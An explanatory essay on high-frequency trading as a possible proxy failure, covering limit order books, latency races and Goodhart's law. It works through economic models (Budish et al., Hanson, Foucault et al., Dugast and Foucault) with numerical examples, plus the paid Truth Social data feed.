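# Speed and valuation in algorithmic trading: a case of proxy failure

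## Prices, trading speed and Goodhart's law

In algorithmic trading, computer programs buy and sell shares, bonds, currencies and other assets. A program takes in data (prices on other exchanges, news headlines, company filings), calculates whether to trade and sends an order, usually without a person checking it. Many of these programs make money by reacting to data before anyone else does. But pension savers, lenders and company managers use market prices as estimates of what companies are worth, and they want those estimates to be right. Most of them care little whether a price took a microsecond or a minute to reach its new level.

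A trader who reacts quickly to true news pushes the price the right way, so being first and being right often go together, but a trader can also be first and wrong. A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a system rewards in place of the one its designers care about, and a proxy failure occurs when pursuing the proxy stops serving the designers' goal. Rewarding speed in trading may be a proxy failure, though this is disputed. The reason speed is profitable lies in how an exchange matches buyers with sellers.

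### The order book

More than half of the world's financial markets use electronic limit order books, according to a 2009 estimate that *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) repeats. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell a number of shares at a stated price or better. If nobody will trade at that price yet, the exchange keeps the order on a list, and that list is the book. In a continuous book the exchange deals with each order the instant it arrives, instead of collecting orders and matching them at intervals. At five seconds past ten the book for one share might look like this:

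| Order | Price | Shares | Arrived | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | $20.05 | 400 | 10:00:01 | Pension fund |
| Sell | $20.03 | 200 | 10:00:04 | Bank |
| Sell | $20.03 | 300 | 10:00:02 | Market maker |
| Buy | $20.00 | 300 | 10:00:02 | Market maker |
| Buy | $20.00 | 100 | 10:00:05 | Private investor |
| Buy | $19.98 | 500 | 10:00:00 | Insurer |

Traders call the buying prices bids and the selling prices asks. The best bid is $20.00 and the best ask is $20.03. The three-cent gap is the spread, and the midpoint, $20.015, is the mid price.

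Most exchanges rank orders by price and then by arrival time. The insurer's order arrived before all the others but ranks last among the buy orders because it bids the lowest price. The bank and the market maker both ask $20.03, so the market maker sells first because its order arrived two seconds earlier.

Now a customer sends a market order, an instruction to trade at once at the best prices available, for 600 shares. The customer buys 300 from the market maker and 200 from the bank at $20.03, then 100 from the pension fund at $20.05. The best ask is now $20.05, the spread has widened to five cents and the mid price has risen by a cent. The price moved because the order used up all the shares offered at $20.03, not because anyone announced a new price. A limit order to buy 600 shares at up to $20.06 would have cost the customer the same, since trades take place at the price of the order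 already in the book. *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) explains this rule with a snapshot of Microsoft shares whose spread was seven tenths of a cent.

*A Deterministic Limit Order Book Simulator with Hawkes-Driven Order Flow* (2025) describes limit orders that wait in the book as providing liquidity and market orders as removing it. Liquidity here means how easily someone can trade right away near the current price. A market maker provides liquidity as a business by posting prices on both sides of the book. If the market maker in the table buys 300 shares at $20.00 and sells them at $20.03, it earns $9.

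To earn that $9, the market maker risks trading with somebody who knows more. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) surveys classical models in which the spread compensates the market maker for this risk. Suppose that news raises the share's value to $20.50. The market maker's offer to sell at $20.03 is now a stale quote, meaning that it no longer reflects public information. A faster trader may buy those shares before the market maker can cancel the offer, a practice known as sniping. Both have seen the same news, but if the trader's order reaches the exchange before the cancellation, the trader gains 47 cents a share and the market maker loses the same amount.

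### Latency and high-frequency trading

Latency is the delay between an event and the moment a trader's reaction to it reaches the exchange. It includes the time the news takes to reach the trader's computer, the time the program takes to decide, and the time the order takes to reach the exchange. High-frequency trading, or HFT, is automated trading whose profits depend on very low latency and short holding periods. The US Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016) describes programs that trade within microseconds or milliseconds (millionths or thousandths of a second), but notes that HFT has no universal or legal definition.

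The course page *High-Frequency Trading* lists five characteristics that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees US share markets, said in 2010 were often associated with high-frequency trading (HFT). HFT firms run extraordinarily fast programs. They rent space for their computers beside the exchange's own and subscribe to its direct data feeds. They open and close positions within very short periods, cancel many of their orders soon after sending them, and try to end the day with as few holdings as possible. A firm that holds no shares overnight has no direct stake in how the company will do next year, because its profit depends on where the price goes in the next seconds.

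HFT firms are on both sides of the sniping race. Those that supply liquidity post quotes, like the market maker in the table, and use speed to update or cancel them before they go stale. Those that demand liquidity trade against other traders' quotes. Aldridge writes that HFT firms had taken over market making on most venues by the late 2000s, so it is inaccurate to describe fast traders only as predators.

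The amount of each has been hard to measure because public records do not show which trades involve an HFT firm. In *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026) used a private Nasdaq dataset that does show this, for 120 stocks in 2009. On an average stock-day, HFT firms demanded liquidity in 33% of the volume and supplied it in 25%. The two figures overlap because a trade between two HFT firms counts in both. The researchers then trained a machine-learning model to estimate the two shares from 24 public variables, such as volume and depth, and applied it to 8,314 US stocks from 2010 to 2023.

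In that panel, a rise of one standard deviation in liquidity-supplying HFT was associated with 28% lower spreads, a measure of trading costs, while the same rise in liquidity-demanding HFT was associated with 38% higher spreads. Ibikunle and colleagues found a similar contrast for information acquisition, meaning investors' efforts to learn what a company is worth before the facts become public. HFT firms choose where and when to trade, so these numbers may partly reflect the stocks and days that attract each kind of HFT, and the researchers put more weight on the signs than on a causal reading. Still, a study that combines the two kinds can report a small average effect when two large ones offset each other.

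### Quick prices and accurate prices

The fundamental value of a share is what it is worth given the cash it will pay its owner in future. If D is the dividend expected in year t and r is the yearly return that investors demand, then

value = D₁/(1+r) + D₂/(1+r)² + D₃/(1+r)³ + …

If investors demand a 5% annual return, a share that will pay $1 a year forever has a fundamental value of $1/0.05, or $20. If it will pay only 80 cents a year, its fundamental value is $16. Because future dividends are unknown, investors cannot observe fundamental value when they trade.

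Short-run price efficiency, which is how quickly a price absorbs news that is already available, differs from price informativeness, which is how well a price predicts fundamental value. In place of fundamental value, researchers usually use something they can observe later. For example, Bai, Philippon and Savov (2016), in *Have Financial Markets Become More Informative?*, measured how much of the variation in companies' future cash flows current market prices predict.

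The share from the order book can do very well on one count and badly on the other:

- *10:00:00.000.* A newswire reports record quarterly sales; one millisecond later the share has gone from $20 to $22, and it stays there.
- *Three months later.* The company discloses that wholesalers had bought far more than they could sell, and cuts its dividend to 80 cents for good, which makes the share worth $16.

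The headline was true, and after the first millisecond nobody could make money by trading on it, so short-run efficiency was as high as it could be. But the price was $6 too high as an estimate of value. Some of that error might have been bad luck, which no market can avoid. However, an analyst could have learned about the unsold goods by phoning a few wholesalers in the first week. The price fully reflected the headline but not the unsold goods, because nobody had made the effort to find out about them.

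There is no settled view on how large a pricing error must be to count against a market. *Experts' earning forecasts* cites a half-provocative suggestion by the economist Fischer Black that a market is efficient if its prices lie within a factor of two of true value, a standard that would allow a share worth $16 to trade at $22.

*Strategic trading and unobservable information*, a theoretical paper, distinguishes a price's informativeness, the total information it contains, from its efficiency, the fraction of the available information it contains. Suppose 100 facts bear on a company's future. In one market, traders have discovered 20 of them and the price reflects 19, so it is 95% efficient. In a slower market, traders have discovered 60 and the price reflects 42, so it is 70% efficient but contains more than twice as much information. Informativeness is the amount traders discover multiplied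 by the fraction of it that the price reflects.

Faster trading clearly helps incorporate information into prices. Whether it also reduces how much information traders acquire is an empirical question. *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?* (Weller, 2018) examines this tension in a large study of US stocks. A market can improve on every test of speed while its prices become worse estimates of value, if traders find out less because others react faster. If they still find out just as much, faster trading is a gain with few drawbacks besides its cost.

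### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the name for the general worry about proxies, comes from monetary policy. In 1971 the British monetary authorities adopted a new way of managing money. The British economist Charles Goodhart called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy" in a 1975 paper, which he republished as a book chapter (Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*). According to an encyclopedia entry in Goodhart's own voice, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), central banks began to target the quantity of money in the early 1970s to control inflation. Each country picked the measure of money that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had picked.

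At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart stated it as a law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant it as a joke based on some limited observation, and he was surprised when people took it seriously. The best-known version came in 1997 from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern's wording is easier to remember and more absolute. Goodhart said only that regularities "tend to" collapse, and a law of this sort cannot be used to predict how far or how fast a given measure will go wrong.

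In some cases the distortion can be calculated exactly. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a statistician who fits a prediction formula to unmanipulated historical data and then publishes it, after which people can alter, at a cost, the data they submit. Suppose a lender's formula adds 2 points to an applicant's score for every unit of some reported quantity, and overstating it by a units costs the applicant the equivalent of 2a² points. The applicant's net gain, 2a − 2a², is greatest at a = ½, so every applicant overstates by half a unit and every score rises by one point, though nobody has become a better borrower. In general, with a weight of β and a cost of (c/2)a², the score is inflated by β²/c. Doubling the weight on a variable quadruples the inflation, so applicants gain most by faking the variables that predicted best in the old data.

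Faking is only one way for a proxy to fail. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished four:

- *Regressional*: whoever selects for a high value of an imperfect proxy also selects for the error in it.
- *Extremal*: strong selection leads to unusual conditions, where the relationship that held between proxy and goal in ordinary conditions no longer holds.
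- *Causal*: somebody acts on the proxy directly, by a route that does not pass through the goal, and so raises the one without the other.
- *Adversarial*: other people, with aims of their own, learn which proxy is in use and exploit it.

Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, illustrates all four kinds with height as a proxy for basketball skill. A random seven-foot person probably plays worse than the best player who is six foot three (regressional). The tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk (extremal). Taking up basketball will not make anyone taller, even though players tend to be tall (causal). Aspiring players who know that scouts look for height may lie about theirs (adversarial). Garrabrant considers the regressional kind the most benign and the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever the proxy and the goal are not identical, and considers the adversarial kind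 the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law.

### Where the proxies are in trading

In a trading algorithm, the proxy is a signal that stands in for value. The signal might be the tone of a headline, or a price change in a related asset a moment ago, and programmers fit its relationship with later prices on past data. The simplest error is regressional. Let a reading M equal the true change in value G plus random noise, with both centred on zero and normally distributed. The best estimate of G is then

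M × variance of G / (variance of G + variance of noise).

If the noise in a headline's score has the same variance as the true change in value, a score of +10% should move an estimate of value by only 5%. A rule fitted in calm months may fail on a day of panic (the extremal case), and a forger who knows how the programs read headlines can write one to mislead them. It is less clear that these errors hurt the algorithm's owner. An owner who sells again within seconds needs the signal to predict what other traders are about to do, and it can do that well even if it is a poor predictor of future dividends. The loss then falls on people who treat the price as an estimate of value.

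Trading profit is another proxy, this one for useful information. The usual economic argument for letting traders keep their profits is that profit pays for research. The analyst who telephones the wholesalers learns that a $22 share is worth $16, sells it, and profits as the price falls. The sale also makes the price more accurate, so in this case profit and useful information go together. But a trader who reads the sales headline a microsecond before everyone else also profits, even though the price would have reflected that information a microsecond later anyway. The exchange cannot pay the analyst at a better rate, because the order book records each order's price, quantity and arrival time but not what its sender knew. Nobody adopted profit as an official measure of information, though, so it is debatable whether Goodhart's law in its strict form applies here.

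Researchers and regulators often use quick adjustment as a proxy for accurate prices. *Warp speed price moves* (2026) proposes to study market efficiency by testing whether share prices jump immediately after companies announce their earnings. The paper correctly calls frequent jumps a necessary condition for efficiency, because where fast traders are active and trading is cheap, a price that drifted for an hour after such news would be a sign that something was wrong. But jumps are not sufficient for accuracy, since the jump from $20 to $22 would pass the same test.

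The reason for relying on such tests is mostly practical. An exchange's records show within a day how fast prices moved, whereas testing informativeness means waiting for earnings from many companies, often over several years. The choice of test can still affect policy. *High frequency trading and price efficiency*, a review on the British government's website, discusses what should happen to market rules if HFT begins to reduce price efficiency. A regulator that measures efficiency by speed of adjustment will not detect such a reduction in a market where prices respond to every headline at once but fewer analysts research companies themselves.

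## Models of why markets pay traders for being first

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, pointed out that someone who knows a fact before other people do can make a large profit by trading with them, even if the knowledge is of no use to society. People may therefore spend too much on finding things out, or at least on finding them out first. Economists had long worried about the opposite problem, that society pays too little for new knowledge because an inventor earns only part of the benefit once other people copy the idea.

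Hirshleifer distinguished foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is knowing early what everyone will eventually learn, such as next week's weather. Discovery is finding something that would have stayed hidden if nobody had looked for it, such as a new drug.

Suppose a crop report due on Friday will show a poor wheat harvest and raise the price from $5.00 to $5.40 a bushel. A merchant who learns of this on Thursday buys 1,000 bushels from farmers and gains $400 the next day, which the farmers would have gained if they had waited to sell. There is no more wheat than before, so if the merchant spent $300 on satellite pictures to get the news early, that work produced nothing except the transfer of $400 from the farmers to the merchant.

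This result assumes that nobody can do anything useful with a day's notice. If a shipper could still redirect a cargo on Thursday, the merchant's buying would raise the price and give the shipper a reason to redirect it, and the early news would have some value. Hirshleifer's starkest case rules this out by assuming a community of identical people who can only exchange what they already have. He asks what they should collectively pay to learn at once which future will occur, and replies, "The answer is: NONE." The blog post *social value of homo economicus* (2009) quotes this passage and objects that it contradicts common sense. The objection is fair for any economy in which people plant, build and hire, because they can change their plans when they hear a forecast.

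The same distinction applies to shares. If managers learn from a low share price that a planned factory would lose money, they may decide not to build it. If the factory is already built, the same information mostly moves wealth from one shareholder to another. This is one reason economists disagree about policy. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) list proposals ranging from subsidies for gathering information to taxes on trading, and write that the welfare effects of these policies remain largely unexplored.

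### Fifty milliseconds for sale

Truth API, a data feed that went live on August 1, 2026, comes close to selling foreknowledge alone. It sends posts from the ten top-trending accounts on Truth Social, a social network where President Trump often announces policy, straight to subscribers' computers. Trump Media & Technology Group, a listed company in which his family trust holds about 41%, owns both the network and the feed. A subscription costs between $60,000 and $100,000 a month, according to Axios' *Wall Street finds new edge behind Trump's presidential paywall* (2026).

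Subscribers to Truth Social's feed read the same words as users of the free app, but sooner. Company officials put the advantage at 50 milliseconds (Sen and Lee, 2026, *Bloomberg, two trading firms agree to pay Trump's Truth Social*), which is about an eighth of the time it takes to blink. At the launch, the company said it had designed the feed for businesses "most impacted by the cost of a delay in information", Deborah Sophia of Reuters reported that day.

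Unnamed sources told Sen and Lee that the customers include the data provider Bloomberg and two high-frequency trading firms, Susquehanna and Jump Trading. Trump Media replied that the story was based on misleading information. The company has told investors that it signed more than ten customers, but Reuters could not confirm the number. If the number is right, the feed brings in at least $7.2 million a year, about twice the company's revenue in 2025.

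It is disputed whether subscribers see the posts before publication. Rogelberg (2026), in *Nearly a dozen firms are already paying up to $100,000 per month*, reports that some economists call the service a form of insider trading. In NPR's *For sale* (2026), former Securities and Exchange Commission official Renée Jones argues that it appears to break insider trading law, while a company spokeswoman replies that the feed carries only already public data. Two press organisations have sued over the service on constitutional grounds. One of them, The Intercept, reports in *Court Orders Trump Media to Hand Over Truth Social Records* (Washington, 2026) that on November 24 a federal judge allowed the plaintiffs to request company records on how the service works.

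The answer matters a great deal in law but little for Hirshleifer's argument, because either way no airline or oil producer can change its plans in 50 milliseconds, so the lead is useful only for trading. Brent crude oil fell nearly 11% after a post on March 23, 2026 that postponed strikes on Iranian energy sites. If oil had been at $100 a barrel and fallen by that much in one step, a trader who sold ten 1,000-barrel contracts just before would have gained about $110,000, more than the highest reported monthly fee. The buyers would have lost the same amount.

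Even to traders, the lead is sometimes worth nothing. Oil markets were closed when Trump cancelled strikes on Iran in a post on the feed's first day. They fell nearly 5% only when they reopened, by which point everybody had read the post. Axios nevertheless presents the post as a live demonstration of the product's value.

Early access is also worth money only while other people lack it. The company's interim chief executive, Kevin McGurn, said that trading firms' suppliers had been copying posts from the site for months. In Axios' *Truth Social to license its data to Wall Street* (2026), McGurn promises "a lot of friction" for those who do not buy directly. A company that sells faster access can make its product more valuable by slowing down everyone else, because the product's value lies in the lead it gives buyers rather than in informing them.

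Some subscribers may pay for the feed to defend themselves. A market maker in oil futures has a reason to subscribe even if it never intends to snipe anyone, because other subscribers can snipe its quotes.

### The sniping race

Budish, Cramton and Shim modelled the race to trade first in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2013; final version 2015). The value of the model's one security always equals a public signal that everyone sees at the same instant. They had in mind pairs such as a fund in New York and a futures contract in Chicago that both follow the S&P 500 share index. When the price of one jumps, everyone knows where the price of the other should go.

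Suppose the security is worth $20 and several equally fast trading firms follow the signal. One acts as market maker, offering to buy one share at a price below $20 and sell one at a price above it. From time to time an ordinary investor, perhaps with savings to invest, trades at one of these prices. The investor pays the market maker the half-spread, which is the difference between the fair value and the posted price.

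Then the signal jumps and the security is worth $20.10. The market maker tries to cancel its stale offer while every other firm tries to snipe it, and only the first message to reach the exchange counts. The market maker is racing all the other firms at once, so with five equally fast firms, it has only one chance in five of cancelling in time.

The market maker has to recover these losses from ordinary investors. The spread settles where

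investor arrival rate × half-spread = jump rate × expected gain from sniping.

The expected gain is the chance that a jump exceeds the half-spread, times the average excess when it does. The equation holds because any firm can choose either role. Let G be the jump rate times the expected gain, and N the number of firms. A sniper wins one race in N and earns G/N. The market maker collects the half-spreads but loses G × (N − 1)/N. If market making paid better than sniping, a sniper would post a narrower spread and take over the business; if it paid worse, nobody would do it at that spread. The two roles therefore earn the same, so half-spread income equals G.

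Now put in numbers. Ten investors arrive each minute and each trades one share. There is one jump a minute, always of 10 cents, up or down, and the market maker quotes one share on each side. With a half-spread of h cents,

10 × h = 1 × (10 − h), so h = 10/11, or about 0.91 cents.

Investors pay 10 × 0.91 cents, or about 9.1 cents a minute. A successful sniper buys a share worth $20.10 for $20.0091, and so also gains about 9.1 cents. The firms race for this gain each minute. With five firms, each of the four snipers earns a fifth of it, about 1.8 cents. The market maker collects 9.1 cents from investors, loses about 7.3 on average in the races, and keeps the same 1.8 cents.

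All traders in this model have the same information. Unlike in the classical models, the spread covers a loss that arises only because the exchange handles orders one by one, and Budish and colleagues regard this loss as an artefact of the market's design. They claim that spreads are wider than they need to be, not that they are wider than before computers took over trading.

The race also makes the order book thin. If only two of the ten investors want a second share, the market maker earns the half-spread on that share twice a minute but still risks losing it at every jump. The half-spread h on the second share must satisfy 2 × h = 10 − h, so it is 3.3 cents, well over three times that on the first.

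Society gets little for the 9.1 cents, because the price reaches $20.10 whoever wins the race. If the market maker wins, it posts new quotes around the new value, and if a sniper wins, the market maker does the same a moment later. The threat of sniping does some good, because without it market makers would have little reason to keep their quotes current, and investors would often see outdated prices. But a threat that made market makers update within a second would be enough for almost anyone who uses prices to make decisions.

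The model does not show that speed makes prices less accurate, because Budish and colleagues assumed a "best case" for price discovery, in which the signal is always right, and included no analysts whom fast traders could discourage. A wider spread raises an analyst's costs only slightly. A cost of 0.91 cents would hardly deter somebody who has learned that a $22 share is worth $16. The thin book is probably a more serious obstacle, since an analyst needs to trade many shares to pay for months of work.

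### Why the prize stays the same

The equation for the spread contains the number of investors and the number and size of jumps, but no latency. Changing each of them in turn gives:

| Change to the example | Half-spread (cents) | Prize per minute (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 9.1 |
| Every firm becomes 1,000 times faster | 0.91 | 9.1 |
| Twice as many investors | 0.48 | 9.5 |
| Jumps twice as often | 1.67 | 16.7 |
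| Jumps twice as large | 1.82 | 18.2 |

If every firm becomes a thousand times faster, the race ends sooner, but the winner still takes the same 9.1 cents. Each firm still has to keep up, because a sniper that alone bought a faster connection would win every race and collect about 9.1 cents a minute instead of 1.8, until its rivals bought one too. Budish and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, since all five firms would be better off if they could agree not to buy. Such an agreement would do little for investors, who would pay the same spread while the firms kept the money they would have spent on cables.

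Cheaper technology does not end the waste either. If a fast connection costs each firm 1.8 cents a minute, five firms can cover their costs, and together they spend the whole prize of 9.1 cents a minute on connections. If the cost falls by half, ten firms can cover their costs, and their total spending stays the same.

In 2010 Spread Networks finished a nearly straight cable between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million. It cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. Within three years, microwave links had cut it to 8.5 and made the cable obsolete. Traders use such links to buy the New York fund and sell the Chicago future, or the reverse, when the price of one has moved and the other has not. Budish and colleagues counted about a thousand of these opportunities a day, worth some $75 million a year. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005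 and only 7 in 2011, but the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded. The number of opportunities rose and fell almost entirely with market volatility, much as the lower rows of the table would suggest.

That is good support for the model, though it comes from one pair of securities in years when firms were still replacing slow links. The result also depends on the firms being about equally fast. A market maker that could reliably cancel before anyone else would have no sniping losses to recover, and competition could then narrow the spread. Faster market makers would then benefit investors, which fits the lower spreads that Ibikunle and colleagues found where fast traders supply more liquidity. Budish and colleagues prefer to remove the race by replacing the continuous order book with auctions at short, fixed intervals.

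### How long information lasts

The sniping model explains why being first pays, but it leaves out any slower kind of information that traders might neglect. The economist Robin Hanson has compared fast and slow information directly by asking how long a piece of information would have stayed private if nobody had traded on it.

A trader who buys a share at $20 and sells it at $21 makes a dollar, whether the rest of the market takes a second or five years to catch up. But the trade makes the price more accurate, and so improves the decisions of people who rely on it, only until the market catches up. The benefit to society therefore rises roughly in proportion to that delay. So does the trader's cost, because the trader must hold the share until others learn what it is worth. If money costs 5% a year, holding a $20 share for a year costs a dollar, which is the entire gain. Holding it for a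 second costs about three millionths of a cent, and the trader can then use the same $20 for another trade. Traders should therefore prefer information that others will learn soon, although society benefits more from information that others would take longer to learn.

Hanson estimates that the fastest information lasts 20 to 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) between markets at the same site, and 50 to 500 microseconds between sites. Information that stays private for five years lasts roughly a trillion to a quadrillion times longer. Hanson multiplies the traders' bias towards fast information by society's preference for slow information, and gets a distortion of 10²⁴ to 10³⁰.

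That number is hard to take literally. Squaring the ratio makes sense only if holding a share for years is costly to the trader and free for society. This is partly true, since the person who sold the share received $20 and can put it to use. But if the trade does use up resources for as long as it lasts, a slow trade brings society a trillion times the benefit at a trillion times the cost. Society then gets the same value per dollar from fast and slow trades, and the distortion is the ratio itself, not its square. The trader's cost is also smaller than 5% a year suggests, because a share normally earns a return while the trader holds it. The remaining cost is mainly risk and the loss of other opportunities.

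Competition limits the distortion further. The sniping prize in the worked example is 9.1 cents a minute, however many firms compete for it. Each new firm reduces the others' share, and eventually the next trader will earn more by studying companies. Hanson's ratio compares one fast trade with one slow trade that earns the same amount, and is not a forecast of how many people will enter each business.

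The argument also assumes that a trade moves the price and that the price stays moved until the information comes out. In an ordinary order book, this may not happen. In the book shown earlier, a purchase of 600 shares raised the mid price by a cent. If other sellers replace the missing offers within a minute, the mid price falls back and the buyer's order no longer affects it. An analyst with little money could therefore correct the price for only a minute, even with information that stays valid for five years.

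The assumption is more plausible in Albert Kyle's 1985 model, on which much of the later theory rests. A dealer cannot tell informed orders from the rest, so he treats every order as weak evidence about value and moves the price slightly and permanently. The informed trader spreads the orders over the whole period. The dealer's remaining uncertainty, measured as a variance, falls linearly to half its initial level at the midpoint and zero at the end. On average over the period, the price therefore contains half of what the trader knows. Doubling the period still doubles the benefit, so Hanson's proportionality holds for a patient trader with enough money and no rival who knows the same thing, but it looks much too generous for a small investor.

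### A fast trader who also estimates value

Hanson treats fast and slow information as alternatives, but one firm can use both. *News Trading and Speed* (Foucault, Hombert and Roşu, 2016) models a fast trader who cares a good deal about whether information is accurate. The paper opens with a contrary claim from a 2014 speech by New York's attorney general: "High-frequency traders do not care if information is accurate or inaccurate."

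They extended Kyle's model by adding a stream of news. A single speculator privately observes each change in an asset's value as it happens. The dealer sees a public and noisier version of the same change, which is the news. A fast speculator can trade before the dealer adjusts the price to the news, and a slow one cannot. The fast speculator's trade at each moment has two parts:

change in position = β × (value − price) × time step + γ × latest change in value.

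The speculator's trading has two parts. In value trading, the speculator moves steadily towards the position that their full estimate of the asset's value justifies. In news trading, whose intensity is γ, they bet quickly on how the dealer is about to react to news. For a slow speculator γ is zero, because the price has already reacted by the time they can trade.

The two parts can point in opposite directions. Suppose the price is $20.00 and the speculator knows the asset is worth $19.90, but the latest change in value was positive. The dealer is about to see good news and raise the price to $20.01. The speculator buys now, sells after the news, and keeps selling over the next hour as the price falls towards $19.90. The speculator has briefly bought an asset they know is overpriced, which is the behaviour that critics of fast trading describe.

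News trading accounts for nearly all of the speculator's moment-to-moment trades, but often not for most of the profit. Foucault and colleagues built the model partly to explain this pattern in real data. They cite Carrion and Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, who found that fast traders who trade against others' quotes earn a large fraction of their profits over relatively long horizons, such as a day. Someone who looked only at the trades would wrongly conclude that these firms profit only from price changes over the next few milliseconds.

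Speed raises the speculator's total profit but lowers the part that comes from value trading, because trading quickly on each new signal reveals information sooner and leaves less to exploit later. The trades reveal more about short-run price changes and less about long-run ones. In the model these two effects cancel exactly, so the dealer's pricing error shrinks at the same rate whether the speculator is fast or slow. On this account speed makes prices neither more nor less accurate, but the dealer loses more often just before news arrives, and trading becomes more expensive for other investors.

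The presence of many fast traders is also a poor sign of how much a share costs to trade. When news is more informative, the dealer moves the price more in response, so the speculator trades more ahead of the news. But the dealer also learns more from the news and is less exposed to the speculator's longer-term knowledge. This second effect is larger, so the market becomes more liquid even as fast trading increases.

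This weakens the idea that fast traders ignore value, but only over short horizons. "Long-run" in the paper means an hour or a day, and a trader who can estimate this evening's price very well may know nothing about next year's dividends. The exact cancellation also depends on the speculator receiving every signal for free. In practice, traders have to decide whether to pay for research. A firm that is already fast might do more research, since it can use each finding twice, once to trade on the news and once to trade on the value. An analyst without fast computers can make only the value trade, and the model includes no such analyst.

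## Models of how quick rough signals displace slow accurate ones

The speculator in Foucault and colleagues' model gets every signal for free, but real traders pay for information, and economists have usually expected them to learn more when it becomes cheaper. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz gave the standard version of this argument in 1980. Suppose an analyst sells a study of a company for $1,000. Investors buy it as long as they can earn more than $1,000 by trading on it, but each new buyer's trades push the share price closer to the value in the study and leave less profit for the others. If the analyst cuts the fee to $500, more investors buy the study, and their trades make the price more accurate until the profit falls to $500. The price never becomes perfectly accurate, because then nobody could earn back the fee. Robert Verrecchia reached a similar conclusion in 1982 for investors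 who choose how precise a signal to buy.

In both models all investors trade at the same moment, so it makes no difference how long a signal takes to produce. *Data Abundance and Asset Price Informativeness* (Dugast and Foucault, 2017) drops that assumption. A program can score the language of a company filing and recommend buying or selling almost at once, while an analyst who studies the accounts and meets the managers gives a better recommendation days later. Quick signals have become much cheaper. Sending a trillion bits of data cost $150,000 in 1970 and 17 cents around 2000. Dugast and Foucault show that cheaper quick signals can make the price less informative in the end.

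### A signal that is sometimes noise

In their model, a share will pay either $1 or nothing, with equal probability, and people can trade it in two rounds before it pays. Some traders have a raw signal, "good" or "bad", in time for the first round. With probability θ, this signal reveals the true payoff. Otherwise it is noise, no better than a coin toss, and the traders who have it cannot tell which. Since a coin toss is right half the time, a signal with θ = 0.6 is correct 80% of the time.

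The processed signal arrives one round later and contains both the raw signal and whether it was noise. Before trading starts, each trader decides whether to buy the raw signal, the processed signal, both or neither. A dealer, who sees the orders but not the signals, sets each price equal to the expected payoff. Ordinary investors also trade for reasons of their own, and their orders make it harder for the dealer to work out what the informed traders know.

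Suppose θ = 0.6 and accuracy is measured by the price's expected squared error. With no signal, the price is 50 cents and always off by 50 cents, so the expected squared error is 0.25. If the price reflects a good raw signal, it is 80 cents, which is 20 cents too low with probability 0.8 and 80 cents too high with probability 0.2. The expected squared error is then 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Once the price reflects the processed signal, it is exactly right with probability 0.6 and back at 50 cents with probability 0.4, so the expected squared error is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10.

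Anyone who relies on the price therefore wants it to reflect the processed signal eventually. Whether the price does so depends on how much a trader can earn from that signal.

Suppose first that the first-round price ignored the raw signal and is still 50 cents. With probability 0.6 the raw signal was right, so a trader with the processed signal knows what the share will pay and earns 50 cents by buying or selling it. With probability 0.4 the raw signal was noise, and the trader has no reason to trade. The expected profit is 0.6 × 50 = 30 cents a share, or θ/2.

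Now suppose the raw signal was good and other traders have already pushed the price up to 80 cents. If the signal was right, the trader buys at 80 cents and gains 20. If it was noise, the share is worth only 50 cents, and the trader gains 30 by selling. The expected profit from finding out which is true is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 24 cents, or θ(1−θ), a fifth less than if the early traders had not moved the price.

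The result depends a great deal on how reliable the raw signal is:

| θ | Price after a good raw signal | Profit if the first price ignores the raw signal | Profit if the first price reflects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $0.60 | $0.10 | $0.16 |
| 0.6 | $0.80 | $0.30 | $0.24 |
| 0.9 | $0.95 | $0.45 | $0.09 |

Early trading on the raw signal uses up profit the slower trader would have made if the signal is right, but creates a pricing error the slower trader can profit from correcting if it is noise. In this simple version, the two effects balance at θ = 0.5. Above that, checking the quick signal becomes less profitable as the signal becomes more reliable.

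Early trading on a headline makes checking it more profitable when the headline is wrong, but an analyst has to decide whether to check before knowing that. In the earlier example of the company with unsold goods, buying on the sales headline lifted the share from $20 to $22, so an analyst who knew it was worth $16 could make $6 by selling it instead of $4. But if nine headlines in ten are sound, most calls to the wholesalers will only confirm a price that has already moved.

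### Competition among the slower traders

The table describes one trader who is too small to move the price. In the full model many traders buy the processed signal, and their orders reveal some of it to the dealer in the second round. The orders reveal it faster if the first price already reflects the raw signal, because the dealer then only has to work out whether that signal was noise.

This matters most where the simple example looked encouraging. With θ = 0.2, a lone trader earns 16 cents if the first price reflects the raw signal and 10 cents if it does not. With 600 such traders for every 1,000 ordinary investors, each earns about 6.4 cents in the first case and 6.7 cents in the second, so having mistakes to correct is no longer an advantage.

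The number of such traders depends on the fee for the signal. Producing a signal costs a fixed amount, and copying it costs almost nothing. Dugast and Foucault give the example of iSentium, which sold trading signals extracted from social media. The complete stream of Twitter messages cost $30,000 a month in 2015, and iSentium charged each subscriber $15,000, so two subscribers covered the cost of the data. Competition between sellers pushes the fee down to the lowest level that covers the fixed cost, and many traders buy the signal at that fee.

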